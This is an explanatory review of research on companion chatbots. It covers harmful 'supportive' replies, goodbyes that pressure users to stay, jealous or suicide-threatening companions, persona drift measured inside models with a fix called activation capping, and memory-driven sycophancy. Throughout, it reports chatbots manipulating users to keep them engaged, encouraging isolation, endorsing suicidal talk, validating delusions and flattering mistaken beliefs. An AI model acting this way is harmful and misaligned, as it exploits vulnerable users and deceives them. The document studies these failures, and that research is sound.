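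Mirroring emotions helps people become close, but it is less welcome when the user is abusive or desperate. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort chatbots' responses to extreme messages. It classed 60 to 70 percent of responses to sexual and violent messages, and about 45 percent of responses to harassment, as playing along. Polite refusals were rare, at about 12 percent even for messages about self-harm. These shares are rough, because GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels only 61 percent of the time.

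Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start harmful exchanges. Their counts support this for self-harm and for the opening turn of a chat. But by the second turn, 780 chatbots had sent their first extreme harassing message, compared with 529 users. The chats are also excerpts that people chose to share, and other forum members often joked about the worst ones, which gives users a reason to provoke more.

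Juneja and Lomidze avoided that problem by generating the conversations themselves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played nine invented users. Eight were men and women with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. A clinical psychologist selected the character descriptions. Each user first chatted with Replika about topics such as childhood and work, then talked through scenarios such as heavy drinking or infidelity, for up to 15 turns per scenario. The 25 scenarios produced 1,674 pairs of messages.

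GPT-5 judged 15.2 percent of Replika's replies harmful, although the researchers' breakdown by character works out at about 14 percent. It agreed with human judgments in 87 percent of a sample. Replika supported or mirrored the user in 91 percent of replies and set a boundary in 1.4 percent. When a character said they intended to do something dangerous, 72 percent of the supportive replies were harmful. Replika told a depressed character who was withdrawing from other people "You don't need anyone else." Another character was traumatised and drank every night, and Replika promised to "help you keep this going".

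None of the replies were harmful in the scenarios specific to anxiety or in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but between 44 and 63 percent were harmful in the eating disorder scenarios. This may be because safeguards detect an explicit mention of suicide more easily than a plan to skip meals, which can look like self-discipline.

Anger and annoyance each appeared in fewer than 1 percent of Replika's replies, far less often than in the screenshots from Reddit. Replika may have become politer since 2023, but the invented users also weren't trying to provoke it, and people on Reddit had picked out its most memorable messages. The researchers designed the scenarios to be risky, so the 15 percent isn't a rate for ordinary use. When they repeated the test on Character.AI, 36 percent of replies were harmful, again mostly because the chatbot was supportive at the wrong moment.

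### Goodbyes, jealousy and quarrels

People often say goodbye to a companion before they close the app, particularly after a long conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps responded. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers found emotional manipulation in 31 percent of Replika's replies to the goodbye, 59 percent of PolyBuzz's, 57 percent of Talkie's, 26.5 percent of Character.AI's and 13.5 percent of Chai's, an average of 37.4 percent across the five. They found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness app.

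The most common tactic was suggesting the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). Other replies made the companion sound needy or hinted at something the user would miss. Some ignored the goodbye, and some described physically holding the user back.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people in the chat, in a randomised trial with 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, then said goodbye. The companion answered with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. After the ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded with them ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), they stayed for 42 seconds.

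When the companion hinted at one more thing, people stayed out of curiosity. Anger also led people to send more messages, often to object. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. In a sample of those who kept typing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, as if the companion had feelings to protect. Another experiment found that the same tactics posed a risk to the companies, because they made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app.

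An extra minute is a small harm, but it could add up for someone who says goodbye every night and already finds it hard to stop. The manipulation came after only four exchanges, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. Flourish showed none, which suggests that companies can avoid it. The test doesn't show whether Luka told its model to reply this way. A model trained on romantic conversations might learn to plead without being told to.

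Longer relationships with chatbots lead to more complicated problems. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. Most also shared parts of their chats as diary entries. Only two had used Replika, and the worst behaviour occurred on other apps.

When a woman mentioned her boyfriend to her Character.AI companion, it asked why she had another man. It also sent notifications to her phone when she visited him, asking why she wasn't with it instead. A Maoxiang user said her companion made every topic sexual. When she objected, it told her that sexuality was part of its nature. The same companion played a professor in an imagined lecture and became fixated on the male student sitting next to her. On another app, BIMOBIMO, a companion blocked its user during arguments. Winning it back used up her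 free messages, and she then had to pay for more.

One woman said her Character.AI companion seemed a gentleman at first. Later it told her she looked like an idiot, objected to her clothes, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to leave. She saw this as relational drift. But another user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book she didn't know, so the cruelty may have been part of the role from the start rather than persona drift.

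Chen and Hiniker argue that such designs exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship, for the benefit of the product. Their argument is persuasive when a quarrel leads to a paywall. But when a companion acts jealous, the model may just be imitating the many jealous lovers in fiction.

### The company's replies and satisfied users

Luka has responded to criticism mainly by changing the product. It made age checks stricter, removed erotic role-play and later restored part of it. Namvarpour and colleagues report that the company also denied having promoted Replika as a sexual partner. They doubt this denial, and in the summer of 2024 they found Facebook advertisements for Replika that featured flirting, role-play and provocative selfies. Kuyda has defended romance with chatbots in general, and predicted in a 2023 Fortune article, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that the stigma of dating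 one would fade.

Many users would agree with her. Before the February 2023 update, positive posts about Replika were about as common on Reddit as negative ones. In a survey that Chu and colleagues cite, 3 percent of Replika users credited it with easing suicidal thoughts. That figure relies on people's own judgment of the cause, but for an app with hundreds of thousands of users, it could mean thousands of people. Others report less loneliness, and at least one experiment with AI companions supports them. Even some of the angry app store reviews came from people who missed what Replika used to be, including one who had used it as a listener "when I had no one else".

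One of the two Replika users Chen and Hiniker interviewed had turned to the chatbot for support while preparing for an exam. She asked whether she would end up alone with her cats, and it told her she would meet plenty of people, "and you have me". When she said she would rather go out and talk to people, it encouraged her and added that it would always be there. After the exam she felt she no longer needed it and decided to delete the app, but its goodbye made her wonder whether she should.

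## Whether familiarity breeds contempt: experiments with people and chatbots

The woman whose Character.AI companion began as a gentleman and later told her she looked like an idiot described a change that also happens between people. If familiarity bred contempt, this change would be hard to avoid in any chatbot that people talk to for long. But the proverb can mean three different things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. It can mean that people like someone less as they learn more about them, that closeness makes people less courteous, or that people who use a machine every day get tired of it or careless with it.

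### Learning more about a person

Norton, Frost and Ariely (2007), in *Less is more*, found that people expect to like someone more as they learn more about them, but that learning more makes them like the person less on average. The researchers had been working with online dating companies whose customers quickly became unhappy. In one experiment, described in Live Science's *Online Dating*, they showed each of 304 daters one to ten traits of a potential date, picked at random from more than 200 that real daters had supplied. The more traits people saw, the less they expected to like the person.

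The proposed explanation is that readers fill gaps in a vague description with their own traits. Suppose a keen hiker reads that a stranger is "adventurous" and imagines a fellow hiker. The next trait suggests that the stranger mostly likes casinos. According to Norton and colleagues, the hiker will then tend to read later traits as further evidence of difference, and like the stranger less with each one.

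Four years later, Reis, Maniaci and colleagues (2011), in *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction*, had strangers talk to each other. In the first experiment, pairs of students of the same sex asked each other either two or six questions, such as what they would change about high school. They then rated their attraction to each other, which here includes liking, closeness and wanting to be friends, on a scale up to 7. Pairs with two questions talked for about two minutes and gave 3.55, while pairs with six talked for about six and a half minutes and gave 4.17. In the second experiment, 110 pairs chatted online one, two, four, six or eight times about whatever they liked, and attraction tended to rise with the number of chats. People who had chatted more also felt they knew their partner better and that their partner was more responsive to them.

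Norton, Frost and Ariely (2011), in *Does familiarity breed contempt or liking?*, objected that these set-ups were unlike everyday encounters and especially likely to produce liking. They also cited studies in which roommates came to like each other less, and American marriages from the 1970s, nearly half of which ended in divorce within 25 years.

The reply by Reis, Maniaci and colleagues (2011), *In Live Interaction, Does Familiarity Promote Attraction or Contempt?*, argues that if every day of acquaintance lowered liking, couples who had dated for years would never marry. In one of the roommate studies, liking fell only among those who chose not to live together again. That answer is only partly convincing, because the roommates who separated had also got to know each other. Its criticism of the original experiments is stronger. A longer list of adjectives is more likely to include a bad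 one, such as "boring". And in a study that compared daters before and after a first date, the second group had come back to the dating site, presumably because their dates had gone badly.

A large replication has since weakened the case further. In *Does learning more about others impact liking them?*, Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025) showed 801 American students four, six, eight or ten of a person's traits. The correlation between the number of traits and liking was 0.01, compared with −0.23 in the original experiment. As in the 2007 paper, students expected to like people more as they learned more about them, but the replication didn't find that dissimilarity snowballs. Students who first saw a trait unlike their own came to like the person more by the fifth trait, after which their ratings levelled off, though they still ended up below those of students who had started with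 a similar trait. Horsham and colleagues didn't repeat the studies with real daters, where the effect may be different. Norton's team had already retreated somewhat after an earlier failed replication, in *Less is often more, but not always* (Norton, Frost and Ariely, 2013).

The two teams eventually wrote a paper together, *When Does Familiarity Promote Versus Undermine Interpersonal Attraction?* (Finkel, Norton and colleagues, 2015). They conclude that both sides had defined the question too narrowly, and they look instead at separate stages of a relationship, beginning with awareness of the other person and surface contact. On a companion app, a user who browses a menu of characters is judging a short description, much like the online daters, while a user who has chatted with one character for a week is closer to the students in the live conversations. On this evidence, chatting should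 increase liking, at least at first.

### Manners with spouses and strangers

People can like each other more and still communicate less carefully. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) tested this in *The closeness-communication bias* using a grid of objects. One student, the director, told another which objects to move. The second student could see everything in the grid, but knew that some slots were hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the mouse", both students could see a computer mouse but only the second could see a toy one, so the director must have meant the computer mouse. Students still picked up the object that the director couldn't see in 24 percent of trials when the director was a friend, compared with 15 percent when the director was a stranger.

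Eye tracking showed that students glanced at the hidden object about equally often with friends and with strangers, but they corrected themselves less well with friends. Savitsky and colleagues think that people monitor a stranger's point of view because they know they have to, and relax with a friend because they assume the friend sees things as they do.

The same paper reports a test of 24 married couples who had been together for 14 years on average. Each person read out ambiguous phrases and tried to convey one of four meanings. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express interest, irritation, suspicion of an affair or a playful guess about a surprise party. Speakers expected their spouse to understand them better than strangers would, but spouses did not do significantly better in statistical terms. This result doesn't show contempt between spouses, though mistaking a joke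 for suspicion could still cause offence.

Research on unhappy couples comes closer to supporting the proverb. *Revisiting "Ill Will Versus Poor Skill"*, by Heyman, Slep and colleagues, describes a 1975 experiment in which people in troubled relationships talked to their own partner and to someone else's. They were far more positive and less negative with the stranger, so they evidently knew how to be pleasant but weren't doing so with their own partner.

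Heyman and colleagues then asked 291 couples on Long Island to discuss one disagreement as they would at their best and another as they typically did. Happier couples were nearly twice as positive when they tried. Unhappier couples barely changed, and couples answered hostility with hostility about as much in both conversations. So some rudeness at home comes from a lack of effort, but some persists even when people are asked to be at their best. The couples always did their best first, so they may have been tired or annoyed by the second discussion, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

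Live Science's *Marriage* also reports on a long-term study by Birditt in which people rated statements such as "My spouse gets on my nerves". In every age group, they viewed their spouse more negatively than their children or friends, and this negativity towards spouses tended to grow over time. Richardson, who reviewed research on aggression, told HuffPost that people are more likely to be aggressive towards those they know and love than towards strangers. She added that nobody knows whether this is because these relationships matter more or because people spend more time in them. A man who spends 4,000 hours a year with his wife and ten minutes with his postman has many more chances to snap at his wife, even if he is no ruder to her per hour.

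### How users' feelings about a chatbot change

Early evidence suggested that people soon tire of chatbots. Tilburg University describes an experiment in which its researchers Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had 118 people, mostly students, talk to the chatbot Mitsuku every other day for three weeks. Mitsuku had won a prize for the world's best social chatbot four times. After each of seven conversations, participants filled in a questionnaire on their experience, including how socially attracted they were to Mitsuku, how much they disclosed and how intimate the conversation felt. The scores fell as the conversations went on, though they would have risen if a friendship had been forming.

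Interviews with Replika users gave different results. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* followed 25 people for 12 weeks and found that their relationships formed gradually, roughly as theories of human friendship predict, although the pace varied a lot. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?*, which ran 11 case studies with a GPT-4 chatbot on WhatsApp, notes the same conflict between laboratory experiments and studies of people in ordinary life. One likely reason is selection, since the students talked to Mitsuku because an experiment required it, while people who find Replika dull can delete it and never be interviewed. Mitsuku was also an older kind of chatbot and probably ran out of interesting things to say sooner.

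*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which dealt with the selection problem by assigning people to chatbots at random. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship. The friendliest chatbots joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user's life, while the coldest were formal and impersonal.

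The researchers controlled this by changing the model's internal numbers instead of its instructions, so that users couldn't talk it out of its manner. They trained a steering vector v, a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added a multiple of it as the model worked:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal representation of the text, h′ is the altered version, and λ is the dose. The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was friendliest at λ = 1 and coldest at λ = −1. People were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a chatbot that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations.

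Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting separately, because a person can have one without the other, as when a smoker still craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them. To measure liking, they asked people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of this narrowing came from people warming to the cold chatbots. The other half came from a mild loss of interest in the friendly ones, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or about three points over the month. People never rated the friendly versions as more helpful than the cold ones. They liked moderate friendliness best, at around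 λ = 0.5, and liked the friendliest version less.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the friendly versions and grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People who had used a friendly version were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet people felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this feeling declined faster with the friendly versions. This makes the result harder to explain as an ordinary friendship, in which the early excitement fades but the friends understand each other better.

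The averages conceal large differences between people. The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The largest group came to both like and want the chatbot more. Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23 percent who wanted it more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person ends up in this group for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal. "Dependency" seems a strong word, because someone who became slightly bored and then felt a bit sad in the final week could fall into the same group as someone who was struggling to stop. This measure also doesn't show whether the chatbot displaced friends or sleep. But a difference of one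 in 11 after ten minutes a day is large enough to matter for products that people use for hours.

Friendlier versions of the chatbot produced no detectable improvement in mental health or loneliness over the month of conversation. People who discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed politics. A comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that discussing politics helped somewhat and discussing personal matters made no difference, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this evidence is weaker.

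People rated the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it remembered them and 33 when it didn't, but they liked it no better for remembering. Even without memory, the friendly versions seemed more personal to people than the cold ones. Much of users' feeling that a companion knows them may therefore come from its manner.

### Rudeness to chatbots

Tiring of a chatbot is different from mistreating it. Some people are cruel to a chatbot they barely know, as some users were to Lee Luda within weeks of its release. In other cases the cruelty depends on a relationship in which the chatbot acts as if it were attached to the user. Popular Science's *Researchers worry about AI turning humans into jerks* mentions a Replika user who threatened to delete his companion so that he could hear it beg him not to.

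At the end of the British experiment, Kirk and colleagues gave participants the chance to say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time and had no obvious benefit. Forty-four percent did so. People who had talked to the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked to it once. The two groups were in separate studies and may have differed in other ways, but there is no sign here that a month of daily contact made people ruder. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, nearly 16 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

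In its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which Popular Science summarises, OpenAI noted that the model lets users interrupt it at any time and worried that such habits might affect social norms between people. Someone used to cutting off a voice assistant might start cutting off colleagues. This is plausible, but OpenAI raised it as a subject for research and had no evidence that it was happening.

The closest thing to a test is *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. Overall, the companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Those who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their social lives, but they also had a stronger desire for connection, and self-reports can't show that the chatbot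 was the cause. Friendly design may matter here, because in the British experiment it moved people's view of their chatbot about 14 points along a scale from tool to friend.

Neither experiment measured manners directly. A proper test would give some people an assistant that tolerates abuse and others one that objects to it, then compare how the two groups treat a slow waiter a month later. Without such a test, the claim that rudeness to chatbots carries over to people is a guess.

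### Whether a chatbot can tire of its user

The best-supported part of the proverb is that familiarity makes people less courteous, at least to each other. There is little support for the claim that learning more about someone lowers liking, except in experiments that used lists of traits. People who used a friendly chatbot daily became slightly bored with it but also sadder about leaving it. These findings all concern human minds, so a companion chatbot that turns nasty in its sixth week needs a different explanation.

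Talking to a user doesn't normally change a model, so it doesn't get bored or build up irritation. It also runs the same kind of calculation for a user of one year as for a new one, so it doesn't make less effort with familiar users, the way the students with the toy mouse did with friends. In the British experiment the chatbot's level of friendliness stayed fixed all month, so the falling ratings probably reflect changes in the users more than in the chatbot. If a chatbot becomes insensitive, the cause must be the text of the current conversation, what its software has stored about the user, or its training.

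Long conversations and stored memory can each imitate human familiarity. A model has learned from a great deal of writing in which old friends insult each other and married couples bicker, so after a long, teasing conversation, another jibe may be the likely continuation. Stored memory can reproduce the mistake of assuming that a friend sees things the same way. Suppose a student tells a chatbot in March to be brutal about her dissertation, which it saves as a preference. In June she writes that her supervisor has rejected a chapter and that she feels like giving up. A brutal reply would follow her instructions, but a person who knew her well would probably notice that something had changed.

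Training can also contribute, because companies often train models on ratings of single conversations, when friendliness is most appealing. A company that looked only at the first session would have seen the 11-point advantage and missed its decline to 4. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a friendliness of about λ = 0.28, not far below the level that produced the most attachment. Training on such ratings could make a chatbot overfamiliar with someone who wants help with a tax return, but wouldn't make it contemptuous.

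A user whose companion has started to mock him can partly tell the three causes apart by opening a new conversation with memory switched off. If the mockery stops, the old conversation or the stored notes were probably responsible, and turning memory back on in another new conversation would help to show which. If the companion still insults him at the start of the new conversation, the company's training or its hidden instructions are the more likely cause, and other users are probably getting the same treatment.

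## How a model's character shifts during a long conversation

A chatbot's manner may shift within a single conversation or over months as stored notes accumulate, and a product update can change every user's companion overnight. Users can only guess at the cause, but researchers can observe some changes inside the model.

### Locating the assistant inside a model

Training gives most chatbots a default character, a helpful and fairly even-tempered assistant, though the same model can also play a pirate or a jealous lover. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default character inside three models that anyone can download and inspect: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. As a model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared these numbers across characters:

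1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from tutor and consultant to ghost and jester, with five different instructions for playing each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which made 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, because a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should answer differently.
3. Another model checked whether each answer really showed the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that passed, so that each role had its own average.
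4. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its normal self.
5. They subtracted the mean of the role averages from the average for the normal assistant.

In symbols, the result is

a = m − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

where m is the average for the normal assistant, r₁ to rₙ are the averages for the roles that the model fully played, and a is the "Assistant Axis". Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If the assistant averaged (6, 2) and the roles averaged (1, 2), the axis would be (5, 0). Only the first number separates the assistant from the other characters, so a drop in that number would mean the model was moving away from its usual self.

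Subtracting any two averages produces a direction, so Lu and colleagues also had to show that this one matters. They searched for the direction along which the characters differed most, without marking which one was the assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical figures such as ghosts and bards to reviewers and consultants, with the normal assistant close to the consultants' end. When they repeated the analysis with personality traits, calm and methodical were at the assistant's end and flippant and bitter were at the other. A model that moves away from the assistant could therefore, in principle, become ruder.

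The direction seems to exist before a company trains a model to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed two models without this training along it, the models more often said they had supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often mentioned a religious purpose. They conclude that later training builds the assistant character partly from these human helpers, and ties the model only loosely to that character.

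### Conversations that move a model

To see whether ordinary conversations loosen that tie, the researchers had another AI model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. They repeated this with three different models as the user. The chatbots stayed close to the assistant's end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about whether AI systems are conscious.

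Individual messages showed the same pattern. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the model in its usual character. Demands that it describe its inner experience shifted it away from that character, as did emotional disclosures, such as a user's account of their hands shaking in a pottery class. People often send messages like these last two to companions and therapy chatbots.

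The meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The word "drift" is therefore only partly accurate, because it suggests that a model slides a little further with each turn. A model may end up far from the assistant mainly because the user's messages have become more emotional, and a practical question might bring it most of the way back.

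Earlier text still has some effect, even in coding. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused a real coding session of 1,242 user turns at various points and asked unrelated questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model would typically say that it had no preferences, but after the coding session it might choose Python and explain why. On a scale from 0 to 3 for sounding like the trained assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the coding session than after meaningless filler text of the same length. The models got the same question in both cases, so the latest message can't explain the difference.

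This is more compatible with Lu and colleagues' findings than it seems. They measured models during coding, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask something personal. The shift also often appeared by the first measurement and didn't steadily grow, which makes it more like a change of register than a decline. Naming a favourite programming language is harmless too. Lu and colleagues found that replies far from the assistant's end were more likely to precede harmful ones, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52) and harm depended on the character. A demon was more harmful than an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

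### Simulated users in distress

Lu and colleagues also examined a few conversations in detail, with a person or an AI model playing the user. In one, the user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone else, and Qwen offered to be someone who would always listen. Qwen supported the user as they withdrew from other people and proposed drastic changes to their life. When they said they would never talk to anyone else, it replied, "I will be with you forever". It also missed what may have been a reference to suicide.

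In another conversation, a user became attached to Llama. It first described itself cautiously as a source of assistance, but later claimed it had never interacted with anyone like them. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama failed to recognise an emergency and endorsed the idea. A different user became convinced that Qwen was waking up and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. In each case, the model's position on the axis fell as the conversation went on.

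These examples were selected, so they show what can happen but not how often. In all of them the model did harm by being too devoted and not by insulting anyone, although bitterness and flippancy also lie away from the assistant's end. For a lonely user, persona drift may therefore look like growing affection, and the user may welcome it. Replika did something similar when it told a depressed character that they needed nobody else, but Replika is built to be a companion and Qwen hadn't been told to act as one.

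### Capping the drift

The researchers' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for how assistant-like the activations can be:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along that axis. The minimum allowed value of ⟨h, v⟩ is τ, and h′ is the corrected version of h.

In the two-number example, v = (1, 0). Suppose the minimum τ is 5 and the activations fall to h = (2, 4) during an emotional conversation, so ⟨h, v⟩ = 2. The shortfall is 2 − 5 = −3, so the rule adds 3 to the first number, giving h′ = (5, 4). The second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, doesn't change. If the activations were (7, 4), they would already be above the minimum and the rule wouldn't change them. This is gentler than the method in the British experiment on friendliness, which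 changed the activations by a fixed amount in every reply.

Lu and colleagues set τ near the typical value for a normal assistant reply. They applied the rule at 8 of the 64 layers, or successive stages of calculation, in Qwen and at 16 of the 80 in Llama. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60 percent. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly.

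The 60 percent figure comes from 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, so it doesn't estimate how much capping would help a lonely user. The evidence on distressed users comes from the same few conversations, replayed with capping on. The capped Qwen still offered support but suggested contact with other people, and the capped Llama recognised the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. However, the researchers reused the user's original messages whatever the model said, while a real user might have taken the better advice or felt rejected and left.

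The other experiments on the axis have similar limits. AI models played nearly all the users, and a real grieving person may write differently, take long breaks or change the subject. The three chatbots were open models of moderate size that answered without reasoning first, unlike most leading products. A single direction also can't capture everything about a character, so a reply could sound exactly like the assistant and still agree with a terrible plan.

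Companions pose a further difficulty because the axis measures distance from a general-purpose assistant, and a companion that plays a girlfriend or an old friend is supposed to be some distance away. Holding it to the usual minimum might make it safer by making it act more like an assistant, but Replika's users reacted badly to that sort of change. A company could in principle calculate a separate axis for the character it wants and set a minimum on that, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

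Ding and colleagues tried a simpler method that needs no access to the model's internals. They inserted one short scripted exchange that stated what the model was and gave an example of how it should answer. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. Their control tests suggest that the exchange's specific content may not have mattered much, and that an interruption like this can be enough to reset a model. They tested the method on coding sessions, so it is unknown whether it would help when a user is confiding in a chatbot.

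### How earlier replies carry a character forward

Researchers noticed drift before they could measure it along an axis. Li and colleagues (2024) gave a model a character in its system prompt and found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains that they suspected "attention decay", in which the instructions lose influence as other text accumulates. A 500-word prompt is half of a 1,000-word conversation but only 1 percent of a 50,000-word one. A companion told once to be kind might therefore follow that instruction less closely late in a long conversation. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

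Attention decay explains how a model loses its old character but not how it keeps a new one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reran one of Lu and colleagues' conversations with Qwen and capped the model only while it was writing replies. This kept the replies near the assistant's end but made little difference to the activations while Qwen was reading the user's messages, which suggests that the character is active only when the model writes. If so, something must carry the character from one reply to the next. The model may do this by drawing on its stored calculations for earlier replies. The experiment covered only one conversation, so the evidence is tentative, but this explanation fits models' tendency to continue their own earlier jokes and promises.

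The clearest way to see models respond to their own style is to let them talk to each other. Li and colleagues did this with copies of Llama 2 70B. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, extended this to 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and adjusted for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation began in much the same place as other models' conversations but ended in a region characteristic of that model. They call this region an attractor because conversations on different topics kept ending there. The same thing happened when they replaced the opposing sides with two neutral participants.

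They then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner. A score of 0 means a model ended up where it would have with a copy of itself, and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's usual region. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67, so some models are much easier to influence than others. Models also picked up habits from their partners. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation itself, and GPT-4o mini was among the models that most increased their partners' flattery.

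Ko and Geiping also describe the best-known attractor, which Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. A similar loop could form between a companion chatbot and a user who answers every endearment with another. But the experiments had no human users, whose conversations are interrupted by boredom, work and friends. In neutral discussions, each model settled at a fairly steady opinion rather than simply becoming more extreme.

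### What stored memory adds

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier replies but not the notes that a chatbot has saved. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of such notes with real users. For about two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

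Each model answered separately with no background, with a student's whole conversation, and with a short profile based on it. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with whole conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
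| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profiles contained less information than the conversations but had a much larger effect on three of the models. Each profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may matter more than the profile's contents. Background that had nothing to do with the user also made some models more agreeable. Random conversations written by another chatbot added 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. GPT-5.1's results show that the problem isn't inevitable. Llama's results are the least reliable, because the researchers had to leave out some long conversations that made it produce gibberish.

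Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recalling Too Well* that notes can also be worse than a full record because they make a model more likely to repeat a user's mistakes. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, later asked a model a related question, and measured the share of questions it had answered correctly on its own but now answered with the user's mistake. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2's share was 5.7 percent when it could read the old conversation and between 18 and 41 percent with three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the share rose only from 1.1 percent to about 3 percent.

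The problem seems to come mainly from condensing a conversation into notes. Suppose a man says that it's fine to read his girlfriend's messages, because couples shouldn't have secrets. The chatbot disagrees and explains why. If the memory system saves only "User believes couples should have no secrets", the chatbot will have no record of its objection the next time he asks about her phone. With one memory system, Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the chatbot had originally supported the user's mistake or criticised it (44 and 42 percent). If the user had admitted the mistake, the figure fell to 7 percent, because the admission went into the notes too. Saving the chatbot's side of the conversation also reduced the problem substantially.

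Other tests found an effect in the same direction. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put a remembered falsehood, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, before factual questions. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56 to 40 percent. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that replies were worded more deferentially when memory was on, whatever the user's background.

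*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median failure rate of 97 percent for sycophancy across 18 models. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that worked best. The result therefore shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary replies are sycophantic. They also tested whether memories turned up where they didn't belong, for example when a detail about someone's education affects a medical answer. The median failure rate on that test was 53 percent, with questions chosen in the same way.

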